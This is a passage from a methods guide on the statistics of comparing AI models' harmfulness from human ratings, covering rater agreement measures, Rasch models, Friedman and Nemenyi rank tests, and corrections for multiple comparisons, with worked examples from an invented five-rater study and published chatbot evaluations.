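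Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) think in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* that the argument over numbers and ranks misses a more basic problem. They advise comparing whole distributions first. One model stochastically dominates another if its share of answers at or above each point on the scale is never smaller than the other's and is larger for at least one point. The dominant model is then more harmful however one spaces the points. Neither D nor E dominates the other, because D has fewer answers scoring 2 or more (30% against 35%) but more scoring 3 or more (15% against 1%). No statistical method can determine which is safer until somebody decides how much worse a 5 is than a 2.

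Howcroft and Rieser favour ordinal models for a different reason, their greater power to detect differences. They fitted ordinal models to existing ratings of computer-written text, used them to simulate new experiments, and analysed each experiment with both an ordinal and a numeric model. The ordinal model had more power in every setting, and with 50 items it did about as well as the numeric model did with 100, which would matter for a small study. However, they generated the data from the same kind of ordinal model that performed better. All four effect sizes they tested were also above zero, so the comparison doesn't show how often each method finds a difference that doesn't exist.

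*Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) defends numeric scoring, although its subject is factor analysis, a method for finding common themes among questionnaire items. For comparing AI models, the best argument for averages is that readers understand them. If the distributions have a clear order, averages will put the models in the same order, and a researcher can report them alongside the full distribution. If the distributions cross, the share of answers scoring 4 or 5 is probably more useful than either kind of average. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) explains that rank tests, which use only the order of the observations, differ from ordinal models, although people often confuse the two.

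### Measuring agreement

Suppose raters 1 and 2 in the invented study classify each of model A's 40 answers as harmful (a score of 4 or 5) or not.

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 2 | 2 |
| Rater 1: not harmful | 2 | 34 |

They agree on 36 answers out of 40, or 90%. But each of them calls only 10% of the answers harmful, and two people who did that at random would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

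κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The low value makes sense here because the raters agreed on only two of the six answers that either of them called harmful. If each rater had called half the answers harmful, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. So a kappa from a set of mostly harmless answers is not comparable with one from a more balanced set.

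The basic kappa treats all disagreements equally, so on a five-point scale, ratings of 1 and 5 count the same as ratings of 1 and 2. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the ratings, so the first pair counts 16 times as much as the second.

Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If four raters out of five call an answer harmful, six of the ten pairs agree, so that answer's agreement is 0.6. The statistic averages this over all the answers and then corrects for agreement expected by chance. Every answer must have the same number of ratings, but the raters can differ from one answer to the next.

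Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with categories, ranks or numbers. It also allows missing scores, which makes it convenient when raters drop out or share the work.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numeric scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Its several forms can give quite different values. Kishore simulated human raters with a variance of 0.871 between items, 0.145 between raters' average severities and 0.391 for everything else. If differences in severity do not count as error, one rater's scores have an ICC of 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391), or 0.69, and the average of three raters' scores has an ICC of 0.87. If they do count, the value for one rater falls to 0.62. When a paper reports only "ICC = 0.87", its individual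 raters could be much less reliable than that.

Differences in rater severity matter if the claim is about absolute levels, such as "fewer than 5% of answers are harmful", but much less if the claim compares two models scored by the same people. The five invented raters would get a mediocre score for absolute agreement, even though they all favoured B.

High agreement does not show that scores are valid, meaning that they measure what they should. Kishore simulated a set of AI raters with a built-in bias toward longer texts. When the same AI rater scored the same texts five times, alpha was between 0.91 and 0.94. The AI raters' average score also correlated at 0.88 with the average of three human raters. The bias was not visible in either figure, and Kishore found it only by comparing the gap between AI and human scores with text length. The gap grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation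 of length. Human raters can share a bias in the same way. If all five are impressed by long safety warnings, they will agree closely but miss a dangerous instruction in the same response.

### How agreement gets lost

Many studies have raters discuss their disagreements and settle on one score, as Khan and colleagues' pharmacists did. Discussion can catch obvious mistakes, but readers can't tell from the agreed scores how far apart the raters were or whether one of them usually gave way. In the variance formula, a panel with a joint score counts as one rater. If panels differ from each other as much as individuals do, the floor on the standard error in the follow-up study rises from 0.055 to √0.015, or 0.122. Researchers should keep and publish the scores from before the discussion.

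*Evaluating the accuracy and communication quality of large language models* (Ünyılmaz, 2026) shows what can go wrong without them. Five chatbots answered 12 questions that families ask about Ewing sarcoma, a rare bone cancer that mainly affects children and young adults. Two surgeons scored all 60 answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which chatbot wrote each one, and settled disagreements by discussion. The methods section names Cohen's kappa, but the paper never reports a value. Instead, it infers strong agreement from a Mann–Whitney test that found no significant difference between the surgeons' scores (p = 0.293).

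That inference fails for two reasons. A non-significant result may be a false negative. More fundamentally, the Mann–Whitney test checks whether one surgeon tends to give higher scores than the other. It doesn't take into account which answer received which score. Suppose each surgeon uses each of the four scores for 15 answers, but their scores are reversed, so that whenever one gives a 1 the other gives a 4, and whenever one gives a 2 the other gives a 3. They disagree about all 60 answers, and kappa is −0.33, but the test gives p = 1, the result that looks most like agreement.

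The paper's numbers suggest a real disagreement. Its question-by-question scores for DeepSeek average 3.25, the highest of the five chatbots and ahead of ChatGPT's 3.17. But the same table gives DeepSeek's overall mean as 2.87, and the paper names ChatGPT the best performer. This may be because the overall means use the surgeons' separate scores while the rows show something else, such as the agreed scores.

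Suppose the surgeons gave the other four chatbots the same mix of scores but differed on DeepSeek, with one giving it one 2, eight 3s and three 4s, and the other giving it seven 2s, three 3s and two 4s. Those scores reproduce the published overall means, standard deviations and p-value, though other combinations may too. If this one is right, the surgeons disagreed on at least half of DeepSeek's answers, and that disagreement decided which chatbot came first. Kappa over all 60 answers could still have been as high as 0.83, because the disagreements would all concern one chatbot. Researchers should therefore report agreement for each model as well as overall.

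### Estimating each rater's severity

When raters score different items, differences in their severity no longer cancel out, and an answer may get a high harm score only because a severe rater scored it. Riley and colleagues weakly recommend rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread, but most of the benefit came in designs they advise against. A many-facet Rasch model is a more thorough remedy because it estimates the raters' severity and the items' harmfulness together, on one scale.

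Sachdeva and Boudol apply it to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about social media comments, 50,070 in all. For each pair of neighbouring ratings, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model is:

log(probability of the higher rating / probability of the lower one) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for the higher rating

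A question is difficult if only extreme comments get a high rating on it, as with the question about genocide. A severe rater here is one who is reluctant to call a comment hateful. Rater 4 in the invented study is severe in the opposite sense, giving high harm scores. If the right-hand side is 0.5 for one rater on a yes-or-no question, that rater has a 62% probability of answering yes. For a rater whose severity is one unit higher, the right-hand side is −0.5 and the probability is 38%.

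Sachdeva and Boudol first estimated values for the comments and questions from human ratings, then placed nine language models on the same scale. All nine were more likely than the median human rater to label comments hateful. In a wider set of 33 language models, the more capable ones were less likely to do so (a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general capability index). All nine models were more likely to label comments about Muslims hateful than their overall severity predicted, and mostly less likely to do so for comments about gay people. An average agreement score would hide these differences, which matter to anyone who uses such models to judge safety.

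The method can also show that a rating scale is not working properly. Higher ratings should have higher thresholds, but for the question about violence, the language models' thresholds were in the wrong order. The usual Rasch remedy is to merge neighbouring ratings. Krippendorff's alpha for that question was still 0.758, so a researcher who had checked only agreement would probably have kept the scale as it was.

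Rasch models, however, require raters to have some items in common, or other links between them, because otherwise a severe rater cannot be distinguished from a harmful batch of answers. Rasch practitioners also treat poor fit as evidence of a fault in the questions or the raters, and do not adjust the model to suit the data. This is useful when designing a scale, but awkward for a developer who already has the ratings and needs an answer. Kishore also notes that Rasch models do not directly show how many raters a future study needs.

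For a small crossed study, the basic Rasch model adds little to a comparison of averages, because each rater's severity already cancels. It also assumes that a rater is equally severe with every AI model. The planned follow-up study has a floor of 0.055 because some raters favour B more than others do, which violates that assumption. Representing this requires an extra term for each combination of rater and AI model, and five raters provide little data for estimating how much those terms would vary among other people.

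## Comparing models by rank: the Friedman and Nemenyi tests and the case against them

Converting each rater's scores to ranks is another way to remove differences in severity. Rater 4 gives model B an average harm score of 2.5 and rater 3 gives it 1.8, but both rank it first. Rank tests use only the ranks, so they don't assume anything about the distance between points on the scale. Machine learning researchers usually start with the Friedman test, which tests for any difference among several models, and follow it with the Nemenyi test, which identifies the pairs that differ. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommended this combination for comparing learning algorithms. The main criticism is that its result for two models depends on which other models are in the study.

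### The Friedman test with five raters

A block is the unit within which researchers rank the models, and here each rater is a block. The ranks below come from each rater's average for each model over the 40 prompts, and rank 1 is the least harmful.

| Rater | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean rank | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

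If the models were equally harmful, each would have a mean rank of about 2. The Friedman statistic measures how far the mean ranks are from that. For n blocks and k models, it is:

12n/(k(k + 1)) × (sum of the squared mean ranks − k(k + 1)²/4)

Here that is 5 × (2.2² + 1.0² + 2.8² − 12), or 8.4.

If the models are interchangeable, each rater is equally likely to produce any of the six possible orders, so five raters can produce 6⁵ = 7,776 equally likely tables of ranks. The statistic is 8.4 or more in 66 of these tables, so the exact p-value is 66/7,776 = 0.0085.

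Software often uses an approximation based on the chi-squared distribution instead, which gives 0.015. *Advanced nonparametric tests for multiple comparisons in the design of experiments* (García, Fernández and colleagues, 2010) gives a rule of thumb that this approximation needs more than ten blocks and more than five models. Demšar considers Iman and Davenport's correction better because the chi-squared version is too cautious. With five raters, though, the correction gives 0.0007, which is much too small. A study this small should use the exact value.

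### The Nemenyi test and its diagram

A significant Friedman result means only that the models are not all alike. The Nemenyi test calls two models different if the gap between their mean ranks is at least the critical difference:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6n))

The multiplier q rises with the number of models to limit the chance of any false positive across the pairs. For three models it is 2.343, so with five raters the critical difference is 2.343 × 0.632, or 1.48. The mean ranks of B and C differ by 1.8, which is significant. A and B differ by 1.2 and A and C by 0.6, so neither of those differences is significant, even though every rater scored B as less harmful than A.

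Researchers often show these results in a critical difference diagram, which Demšar introduced. It places the models along a line at their mean ranks and draws a bar joining those whose mean ranks do not differ significantly. In this example, one bar would join B to A and another would join A to C. The two bars mean that there are too few data to say where A belongs, not that A is equal to both B and C, which would be impossible if B and C differ.

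The Friedman test can also find a difference when the follow-up test finds none. Demšar's worked example compares four versions of a decision-tree algorithm on 14 data sets. The Friedman test is significant, but the largest gap in mean rank is 1.18, below the critical difference of 1.25. The same thing happened with different follow-up tests in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, where experts scored three chatbots' answers. In two of the areas they scored, the overall test was significant, but no two chatbots differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons.

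Making fewer comparisons lowers the critical difference. If Demšar had tested only whether any of the three tuned versions beat the original, there would have been three comparisons instead of six. The critical difference would have been 1.16, and the best version's lead over the original would have exceeded it. Researchers must choose which comparisons to make before they see the ranks.

### The case for mean ranks

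Demšar was writing about algorithms tested on unrelated data sets. An accuracy of 90% on one data set may be a greater achievement than 95% on another, so averaging accuracy across them means little, and one very good result can offset many poor ones. Ranks don't require a common scale or a normal distribution, and outliers have little effect on them. Using a single threshold for every pair of algorithms also makes the results easy to show.

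This argument applies only partly to human ratings. Raters who share a rubric are at least trying to use the same scale, so an average gap of 0.3 points has some meaning, although one rater may use the whole scale while another gives mostly middle scores. Ranks also discard information that matters for safety. Rater 3 scores A only 0.1 above B and rater 4 scores it 0.5 above, but both contribute the same difference in rank.

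### How the other models change the verdict

Suppose the study had included model G instead of model C. The five raters give G average harm scores of 2.0, 2.4, 1.85, 2.7 and 2.3, each above that rater's score for B and below their score for A. Each rater now ranks B first, G second and A third. The gap between the average ranks of A and B grows to 2.0 and becomes significant under the Nemenyi test, although the scores for A and B have not changed.

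| Third model in the study | Gap between A and B | Critical difference | Nemenyi verdict on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.2 | 1.48 | Not different |
| G | 2.0 | 1.48 | Different |
| None | 1.0 | 0.88 | Different |

The last row has a separate problem, because with two models the Nemenyi test becomes a large-sample approximation to the sign test, which counts how many raters prefer each model. When all five raters prefer the same model, the exact sign test gives p = 0.0625, as calculated earlier, but the approximation gives 0.025. Demšar's table of critical values contains the same error, listing five wins out of five as significant at 0.05.

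The p-value for a comparison of two models still depends on the third model when it is calculated exactly. Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues (2017), in *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*, give a fast method for finding the exact p-value of the difference between two models' rank sums, before any correction for multiple comparisons. For A and B, this p-value is 0.079 when the third model is C and 0.0003 when it is G.

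Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, argue for abandoning the test because of this dependence. Their simplest example compares two algorithms, here called X and Y, on 20 data sets. X scores 50% on ten of them and 80% on the other ten, while Y does the reverse, so a direct comparison gives p = 1. Benavoli and colleagues then add three algorithms. On the first ten data sets, all three fall between X and Y, which puts Y four places ahead. On the other ten, none does, so X is only one place ahead. The average gap is 1.5 ranks in Y's favour, just over the critical difference of 1.4, so Y comes out as significantly better than X even though the two perform equally well overall.

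In the second example, the mean-ranks test makes the opposite error and misses a real difference. Y is better than X by 1.5 standard deviations, and the other three algorithms are far better than both. With 20 data sets, a sign test on X and Y alone detects the difference 94% of the time. The mean-ranks test detects it 4.6% of the time, even with no correction for multiple comparisons. The three strong algorithms never rank between X and Y, so they do not widen the gap in rank. But the formula assumes that all five algorithms are interchangeable, which would make the gap much more variable than it is. As a result, Y has to beat X on all 20 data sets for the test to detect the difference.

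The third example compares two classifiers, naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, using real accuracy figures for seven classifiers on 54 data sets. When the analysis also included a decision tree and a classifier called AODE, the test statistic for the two was 3.06, above the threshold of 2.64. When a second kind of decision tree replaced AODE, the statistic fell to 2.46. The difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs of other classifiers. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = 0.0002 every time, because it uses only the results of the two classifiers being compared.

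This lets researchers skew the comparison, deliberately or by accident. A reviewer of Benavoli and colleagues' paper gave the example of a researcher who enters a new algorithm along with several weaker variants of it. When the new algorithm beats its rival, the variants may also beat the rival and push it several places down, but when the rival wins, it is only one place ahead of the new algorithm. In a safety study, a developer could produce the same effect by including earlier versions of its own model, which would be normal practice.

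Adding models to a comparison can also hide a difference. Suppose 11 raters all score B as less harmful than A, and rank every other model below both. The average ranks of A and B then differ by 1. With one other model in the study, the critical difference is just under 1.0, so the test finds a significant difference between A and B. With three others, the critical difference is 1.84, so it does not. A developer that wanted to report "no significant difference" in harm between an old model and a new one could do so by adding some obviously worse models.

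The test does not reliably control false positives either. Suppose A and B are equally harmful, with half of all raters scoring A lower and half scoring B lower, and a third model, a blend of the two, always scores between them. With 20 raters, the critical difference is 0.74. The gap between A and B reaches it whenever 14 or more raters score the same one lower, which happens by chance 12% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues cite a more general result by the statistician Michael Fligner, that if one model differs from the rest, the test no longer guarantees a 5% limit on false positives among the equal models.

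Mean ranks are a sensible way to describe where each model stands in a fixed field, such as all the models a company might buy. But the critics are right that a third model's harmfulness should have no bearing on the claim that B is safer than A, which is about only two models. Demšar himself later joined Benavoli in proposing Bayesian tests instead.

### Too few blocks to separate neighbours

García and Herrera (2008) criticised the Nemenyi test for low power eight years before Benavoli and colleagues' paper. *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”* compares five classifiers (ten pairs) on 30 data sets. The Nemenyi test finds significant differences in four pairs, while Holm's correction, which relaxes the threshold after each significant result, finds them in five.

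Two further methods use the logical connections between the comparisons. If B differs from C, A cannot be equal to both, so at least one more pair must differ. The correction therefore need not allow for impossible combinations. Shaffer's method finds six pairs, and Bergmann and Hommel's finds eight. García and Herrera advise against using the Nemenyi test at all.

In the invented example, these methods don't change the conclusions. After separating B from C, Shaffer's method tests A against B at the full 0.05 level, but the exact p-value is 0.079. The improved corrections also use the same gaps in mean rank, so their results still depend on which models are in the study.

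The formula for the critical difference sets a harder limit on small studies. If two models have adjacent ranks in every block, always in the same order, their mean ranks differ by exactly 1, so the Nemenyi test can separate them only if the critical difference is at most 1. This requires the number of blocks, n, to be at least q²k(k + 1)/6, which is 11 blocks for three models and 38 for five. With fewer blocks, the test cannot separate the two models, however large or consistent the difference in their scores.

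*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares seven methods of explaining AI predictions on six data sets. The Nemenyi test can separate two of these methods only if their average ranks differ by about 3.68 or more, and the largest possible difference is 6. The test could not separate the three strongest methods from one another on any metric. Separating two methods whose average ranks differ by one would have taken 82 data sets.

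In *Ranking the scores of algorithms with confidence*, Foucart, Elskens and Decaestecker (2025) found the same limit in simulations. They generated scores for five or ten algorithms on 20 or 40 test cases and gradually increased the true differences between the algorithms. The Nemenyi test never gave any algorithm a rank of its own, even when the differences were enormous. Signed-rank tests with Holm's correction detected more of the true differences between pairs. When all the algorithms were equal, both methods kept false positives to around 3–5%.

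Foucart and colleagues also suggest reporting a range of ranks for each model. The range starts at 1 plus the number of models significantly better than it, and ends at the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. With the original three models and the Nemenyi test, B's range is 1 to 2, A's is 1 to 3 and C's is 2 to 3. This is clearer than a critical difference diagram because readers can see at once that A could hold any of the three ranks.

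### The signed-rank test and the t-test with five raters

As a replacement, Benavoli and colleagues generally prefer the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It takes the difference between two models' scores for each rater, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the differences favouring each model. The differences between A and B are 0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, so their ranks are 3, 4, 1, 5 and 2. All five favour B, so the totals are 15 for B and 0 for A.

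That is the most extreme result possible. If differences between equally harmful models are symmetrical around zero, its two-sided p-value is 0.0625, the same as the sign test's. The smallest two-sided p-value that n raters can produce is 2 divided by 2ⁿ, so the signed-rank test cannot reach 0.05 with five raters.

With six raters, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, and reaching it requires unanimity. If 80% of all possible raters would favour B, six raters would all favour it only 26% of the time. Comparing several models takes more raters because the threshold for each pair is stricter. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of pairs, a unanimous result can reach significance with seven raters for three models and nine for five. The Nemenyi test needs 11 raters for three models and 38 for five to separate models adjacent in rank.

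Benavoli and colleagues' advice is sound for 20 or 54 data sets, but a study with five raters that follows it cannot get a significant two-sided result. One alternative is the paired t-test, which gave p = 0.013 for A and B earlier. The table compares the methods on all three pairs. The last two columns are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Pair | Average gap | Raters who agree on the order | Nemenyi | Signed-rank p-value | t-test p-value |
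|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 5 of 5 | Not different | 0.0625 | 0.013 |
| B and C | 0.46 | 5 of 5 | Different | 0.0625 | 0.0008 |
| A and C | 0.16 | 4 of 5 | Not different | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The t-test gets its lower p-values by assuming that the differences come from a normal distribution. With five differences, a test that assumes only symmetry cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. Five differences are also too few to show whether the normality assumption is true. Demšar points out that the t-test depends most on normality when samples are small, which is also when normality tests are least likely to detect a departure from it.

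A rater who favours B unusually strongly can raise the t-test's p-value, making the evidence for B look weaker. Suppose rater 4 favoured B by 1.5 points instead of 0.5. The average gap would rise to 0.50, but the standard error would rise proportionally more, and the t-test's p-value would go from 0.013 to 0.12. The signed-rank test would still give 0.0625. In Demšar's experiments on real algorithms, using ten data sets at a time, the signed-rank test nearly always gave lower p-values than the t-test, probably because the differences were not normally distributed.

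With five raters, the t-test is still a reasonable choice if the researcher planned it in advance, since each rater's difference is an average over 40 prompts and no single odd score can dominate it. Averaging over prompts doesn't protect against an odd rater, so the paper should print all five differences. If the conclusion matters, recruiting two or three more raters is better than arguing about which test to rely on.

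### A comparison matrix and magnitude-aware ranks

Even with signed-rank tests, whether two models differ significantly can depend on which other models are compared, because of the correction for multiple comparisons. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, show this with published accuracy figures for 23 time-series classifiers on 108 data sets. They picked four of the classifiers and tried every way of adding four more, 3,876 in all. After Holm's correction, there were four different patterns of significant differences among the original four, one appearing with 1,876 of the added sets and another with 123.

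Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose an alternative, a matrix with a cell for each pair of models. Each cell contains the average difference, the number of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected signed-rank p-value. Adding another model to the study doesn't change the existing cells. It also doesn't change the order of any two existing models, because the matrix lists models by average score instead of mean rank.

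The table of three pairs above is close to such a matrix, and it gives readers more information than a critical difference diagram would. However, nothing limits false positives across the whole matrix, and with 20 models there are 190 pairs. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues accept this because they treat the p-values as descriptions of the results on a benchmark, not as predictions about new data. That reason doesn't apply to a safety study whose conclusions are meant to generalise to new raters.

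Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, address a different complaint, that ranks treat a tiny win and a huge one alike. They multiply each rank by a weight:

weight = (best score − worst score)/(this model's score − worst score)

The best model has a weight of 1, and a model's weight grows as its score approaches the worst. The formula would divide by zero for the worst model, so a separate rule gives that model the largest weight. Rajabinasab and colleagues then average the weighted ranks and adjust the critical difference to their spread.

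One of their six synthetic scenarios resembles a safety problem. A model beats its rival by 0.81 to 0.80 on 30 data sets but loses by 0.10 to 0.95 on the other ten. Ordinary ranks favour the first model, while the weighted ranks favour its rival. A plain average also favours the rival, by 0.84 to 0.63. It is easier to explain than weighted ranks and works well enough when all the scores are on one scale.

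The weights also reintroduce the third-model problem, because they depend on the best and worst scores in the study. For rater 1 in the invented example, A has a weight of 2.5 and a weighted rank of 5 when C is in the study. If G replaces C, A becomes the worst model and its weighted rank rises to 15. Rajabinasab and colleagues advise relying on signed-rank tests with Holm's correction for strict decisions about significance, so their method would not help a study with five raters make such a decision.

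### Using prompts as blocks

Researchers can also treat each prompt as a block, averaging the raters' scores for each answer and ranking the models within each prompt. The invented study would then have 40 blocks instead of five, and the critical difference would fall from 1.48 to 0.52. The smallest possible p-value would no longer be a concern.

But the claim would then be about prompts like these 40 rather than people like these five. The gap between mean ranks would probably shrink too, because ranking within each prompt counts the prompts on which A did better than B, which a rater's average hides. Ranking the models separately for each of the 200 combinations of rater and prompt would cut the critical difference to 0.23, but this is pseudoreplication, since the Friedman test assumes independent blocks.

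*Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses* shows how much the choice of blocks can matter. Three evaluators scored three chatbots' answers, and the analysis used the 20 questions as blocks. On every question, ChatGPT had a better safety score than Gemini and Copilot, which tied. The Friedman statistic was 40, the highest possible for 20 blocks and three models, with p below 0.001. The paper also reports a Kendall's W of 1, which here means perfect agreement between questions, not between evaluators. If the three evaluators had been the blocks and had all put ChatGPT first with the others tied, the exact p-value would have been 1/9, or 0.11. The study is therefore strong evidence about similar questions but weak evidence about what other dental experts would think.

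A prompt on which all the models tie gives no information about which is safer, so a study with many prompts can still have few useful blocks. In *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, five chatbots answered 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, and clinicians judged 31 of the 305 answers unsafe or potentially unsafe. Those 31 answers came from at most 31 questions, so all five chatbots were judged safe on at least 30 questions. The rate of unsafe or potentially unsafe answers ranged from 6.6% to 14.8% across the chatbots, but Cochran's Q test, a version of the Friedman test for yes-or-no outcomes, gave p = 0.627. The paper rightly warns that this is not evidence of equal safety. Accuracy scores differed on many more questions, and comparing them across the same 61 blocks gave p < 0.001.

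Using prompts as blocks also makes rare, severe failures easy to miss. If A gives working instructions for a weapon in reply to one prompt, it loses one block, just as it would if it had been slightly more careless than B on that prompt. With raters as blocks, the failure at least worsens every rater's average score for A.

Running the test both ways is easy, and reporting both results is more informative than choosing one. But two significant results would not show that new raters would prefer B on new prompts, because each test treats either the prompts or the raters as fixed.

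## Correcting for many comparisons, and when not to

Each extra test on the same ratings is another chance for a false positive. The invented study has three models and one harm score, so it needs three pairwise tests. With five models there are ten pairs, and if raters score every answer on six dimensions of safety, such as help with weapons, privacy and advice on self-harm, there are 60 tests. Even if the models are identical on every dimension, a threshold of 0.05 will produce 60 × 0.05 = 3 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

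The comparisons are not independent, because they share models, prompts and raters. This lowers the 95% chance of at least one false positive but leaves the average number at three, so false positives tend to come in clusters. A model that happens to give unusually good answers in one evaluation may beat several others on several dimensions, which can look like a consistent pattern.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

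The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, m. With 60 tests, a result is significant at the 0.05 level only if its p-value is at most 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. This controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a set (or family) of tests. It works however the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

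Holm's procedure controls the same error rate but finds more real differences:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until the largest faces 0.05.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all those with larger p-values are not significant.

Holm's procedure is never stricter than Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except that it easily gives matching confidence intervals.

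The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. With 20 significant results, it tolerates about one false one:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/m, the next with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on.
3. Find the largest p-value that is within its threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant, even if some of them missed their own thresholds.

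The basic version guarantees this rate for independent tests and for some kinds of related ones.

Papers often report adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. For three tests, Holm multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1. An adjusted value also can't be lower than the one before it. Here are the paired t-tests from the invented study:

| Pair | Raw p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
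|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.0008 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| A and B | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| A and C | 0.099 | 0.298 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

All three procedures find a significant difference between B and both other models, whereas the Nemenyi test found one only between B and C. The result still applies only to these 40 prompts, because correcting a p-value does not broaden the claim it tests. The signed-rank test needs at least seven raters for any of three pairs to remain significant after correction, and would need at least 12 for a family of 60 tests.

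### Significant overall, but not for any pair

*How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* shows how much correction can matter. Three neurosurgeons, who did not know which chatbot wrote which answer, scored answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to 30 questions that patients ask after spinal surgery. They used scales from 1 to 4, and their scores for each answer were averaged. The Friedman test compared all three chatbots on each outcome, and signed-rank tests then compared them in pairs.

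| Outcome | Overall p-value | Lowest p-value for a pair | The same pair after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Completeness | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Clarity | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| Relevance | 0.043 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| Patient safety | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Accuracy | 0.158 | 0.035 | 0.105 |

For relevance and patient safety, the overall test is significant but no pairwise comparison is. This can happen because weak evidence from several comparisons can add up to an overall difference without being strong enough to identify any one pair. Also, only the signed-rank test takes account of the sizes of the differences, and with p-values this close to 0.05, that alone could put the tests on opposite sides of the threshold.

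The table corrects for the three pairs within each outcome, but not for testing six outcomes. When the paper applied Holm's procedure to the six overall tests, only quality and completeness remained significant, and patient safety's p-value rose to 0.129. The six outcomes are also not independent, because quality is the sum of clarity, completeness, relevance and patient safety.

Without correction, eight of the study's 18 pairwise tests are significant. Correcting within each outcome leaves five, and so does the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across all 18. Bonferroni across all 18 leaves only one, the difference in quality between Gemini and Claude. The same scores can therefore give different numbers of significant results, so readers need to know which tests the researchers counted as one family.

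### Whether to correct at all

In machine learning, the standard advice is to correct whenever a study compares more than two methods. García and colleagues say that researchers should not use uncorrected pairwise tests for such comparisons. The best argument for their position comes from the European medicines regulator's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002), which says that multiple tests can distort conclusions "whenever there is an opportunity to choose the most favourable result". A developer who ran 60 tests and got three favourable results by chance could base an announcement on those three.

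According to *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020), the clearest objection to correction comes from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), Rothman argues that correction protects against false positives only by hiding real effects. He also objects that it treats chance as the default explanation for everything, although scientists study nature because they expect to find regularities. In his view, they should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

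*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. In the invented study, the difference between A and B has a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.026. If the raters had also scored five other dimensions and those showed no significant differences, the adjusted p-value for the same harm scores would have been 0.225. This resembles the third-model problem with mean ranks, and a developer could exploit it similarly, by adding irrelevant dimensions until a worrying difference was no longer significant.

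Bonferroni limits false positives even when some of the differences are real, so a researcher can use it to make a statement about each pair. Frane makes this point in reply to another complaint about Bonferroni, that it tests only whether all the null hypotheses are true together, which critics say nobody wants to know. The reply answers that complaint, but not Rothman's point about missed effects.

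Rubin (2021), in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, argues that whether to correct depends on the claim. Suppose a developer claims that B is safer than A on at least one of six dimensions. The developer should correct, because any one significant result would support the claim, which gives six chances to be wrong. A claim that B is safer on all six needs no correction, because every test has to be significant. Separate claims about each dimension also need no correction, because each depends on a single test with its own 5% false-positive rate. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, accepts that 20 such tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, but says this is irrelevant to any individual test.

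Rubin's logic is sound, but developers rarely make a separate safety claim for each dimension they test. A developer that tests six dimensions, finds one significant difference and announces that "B is safer" has made an at-least-one claim. Readers can check for this by asking whether the developer would have announced the same thing if a different dimension had been significant.

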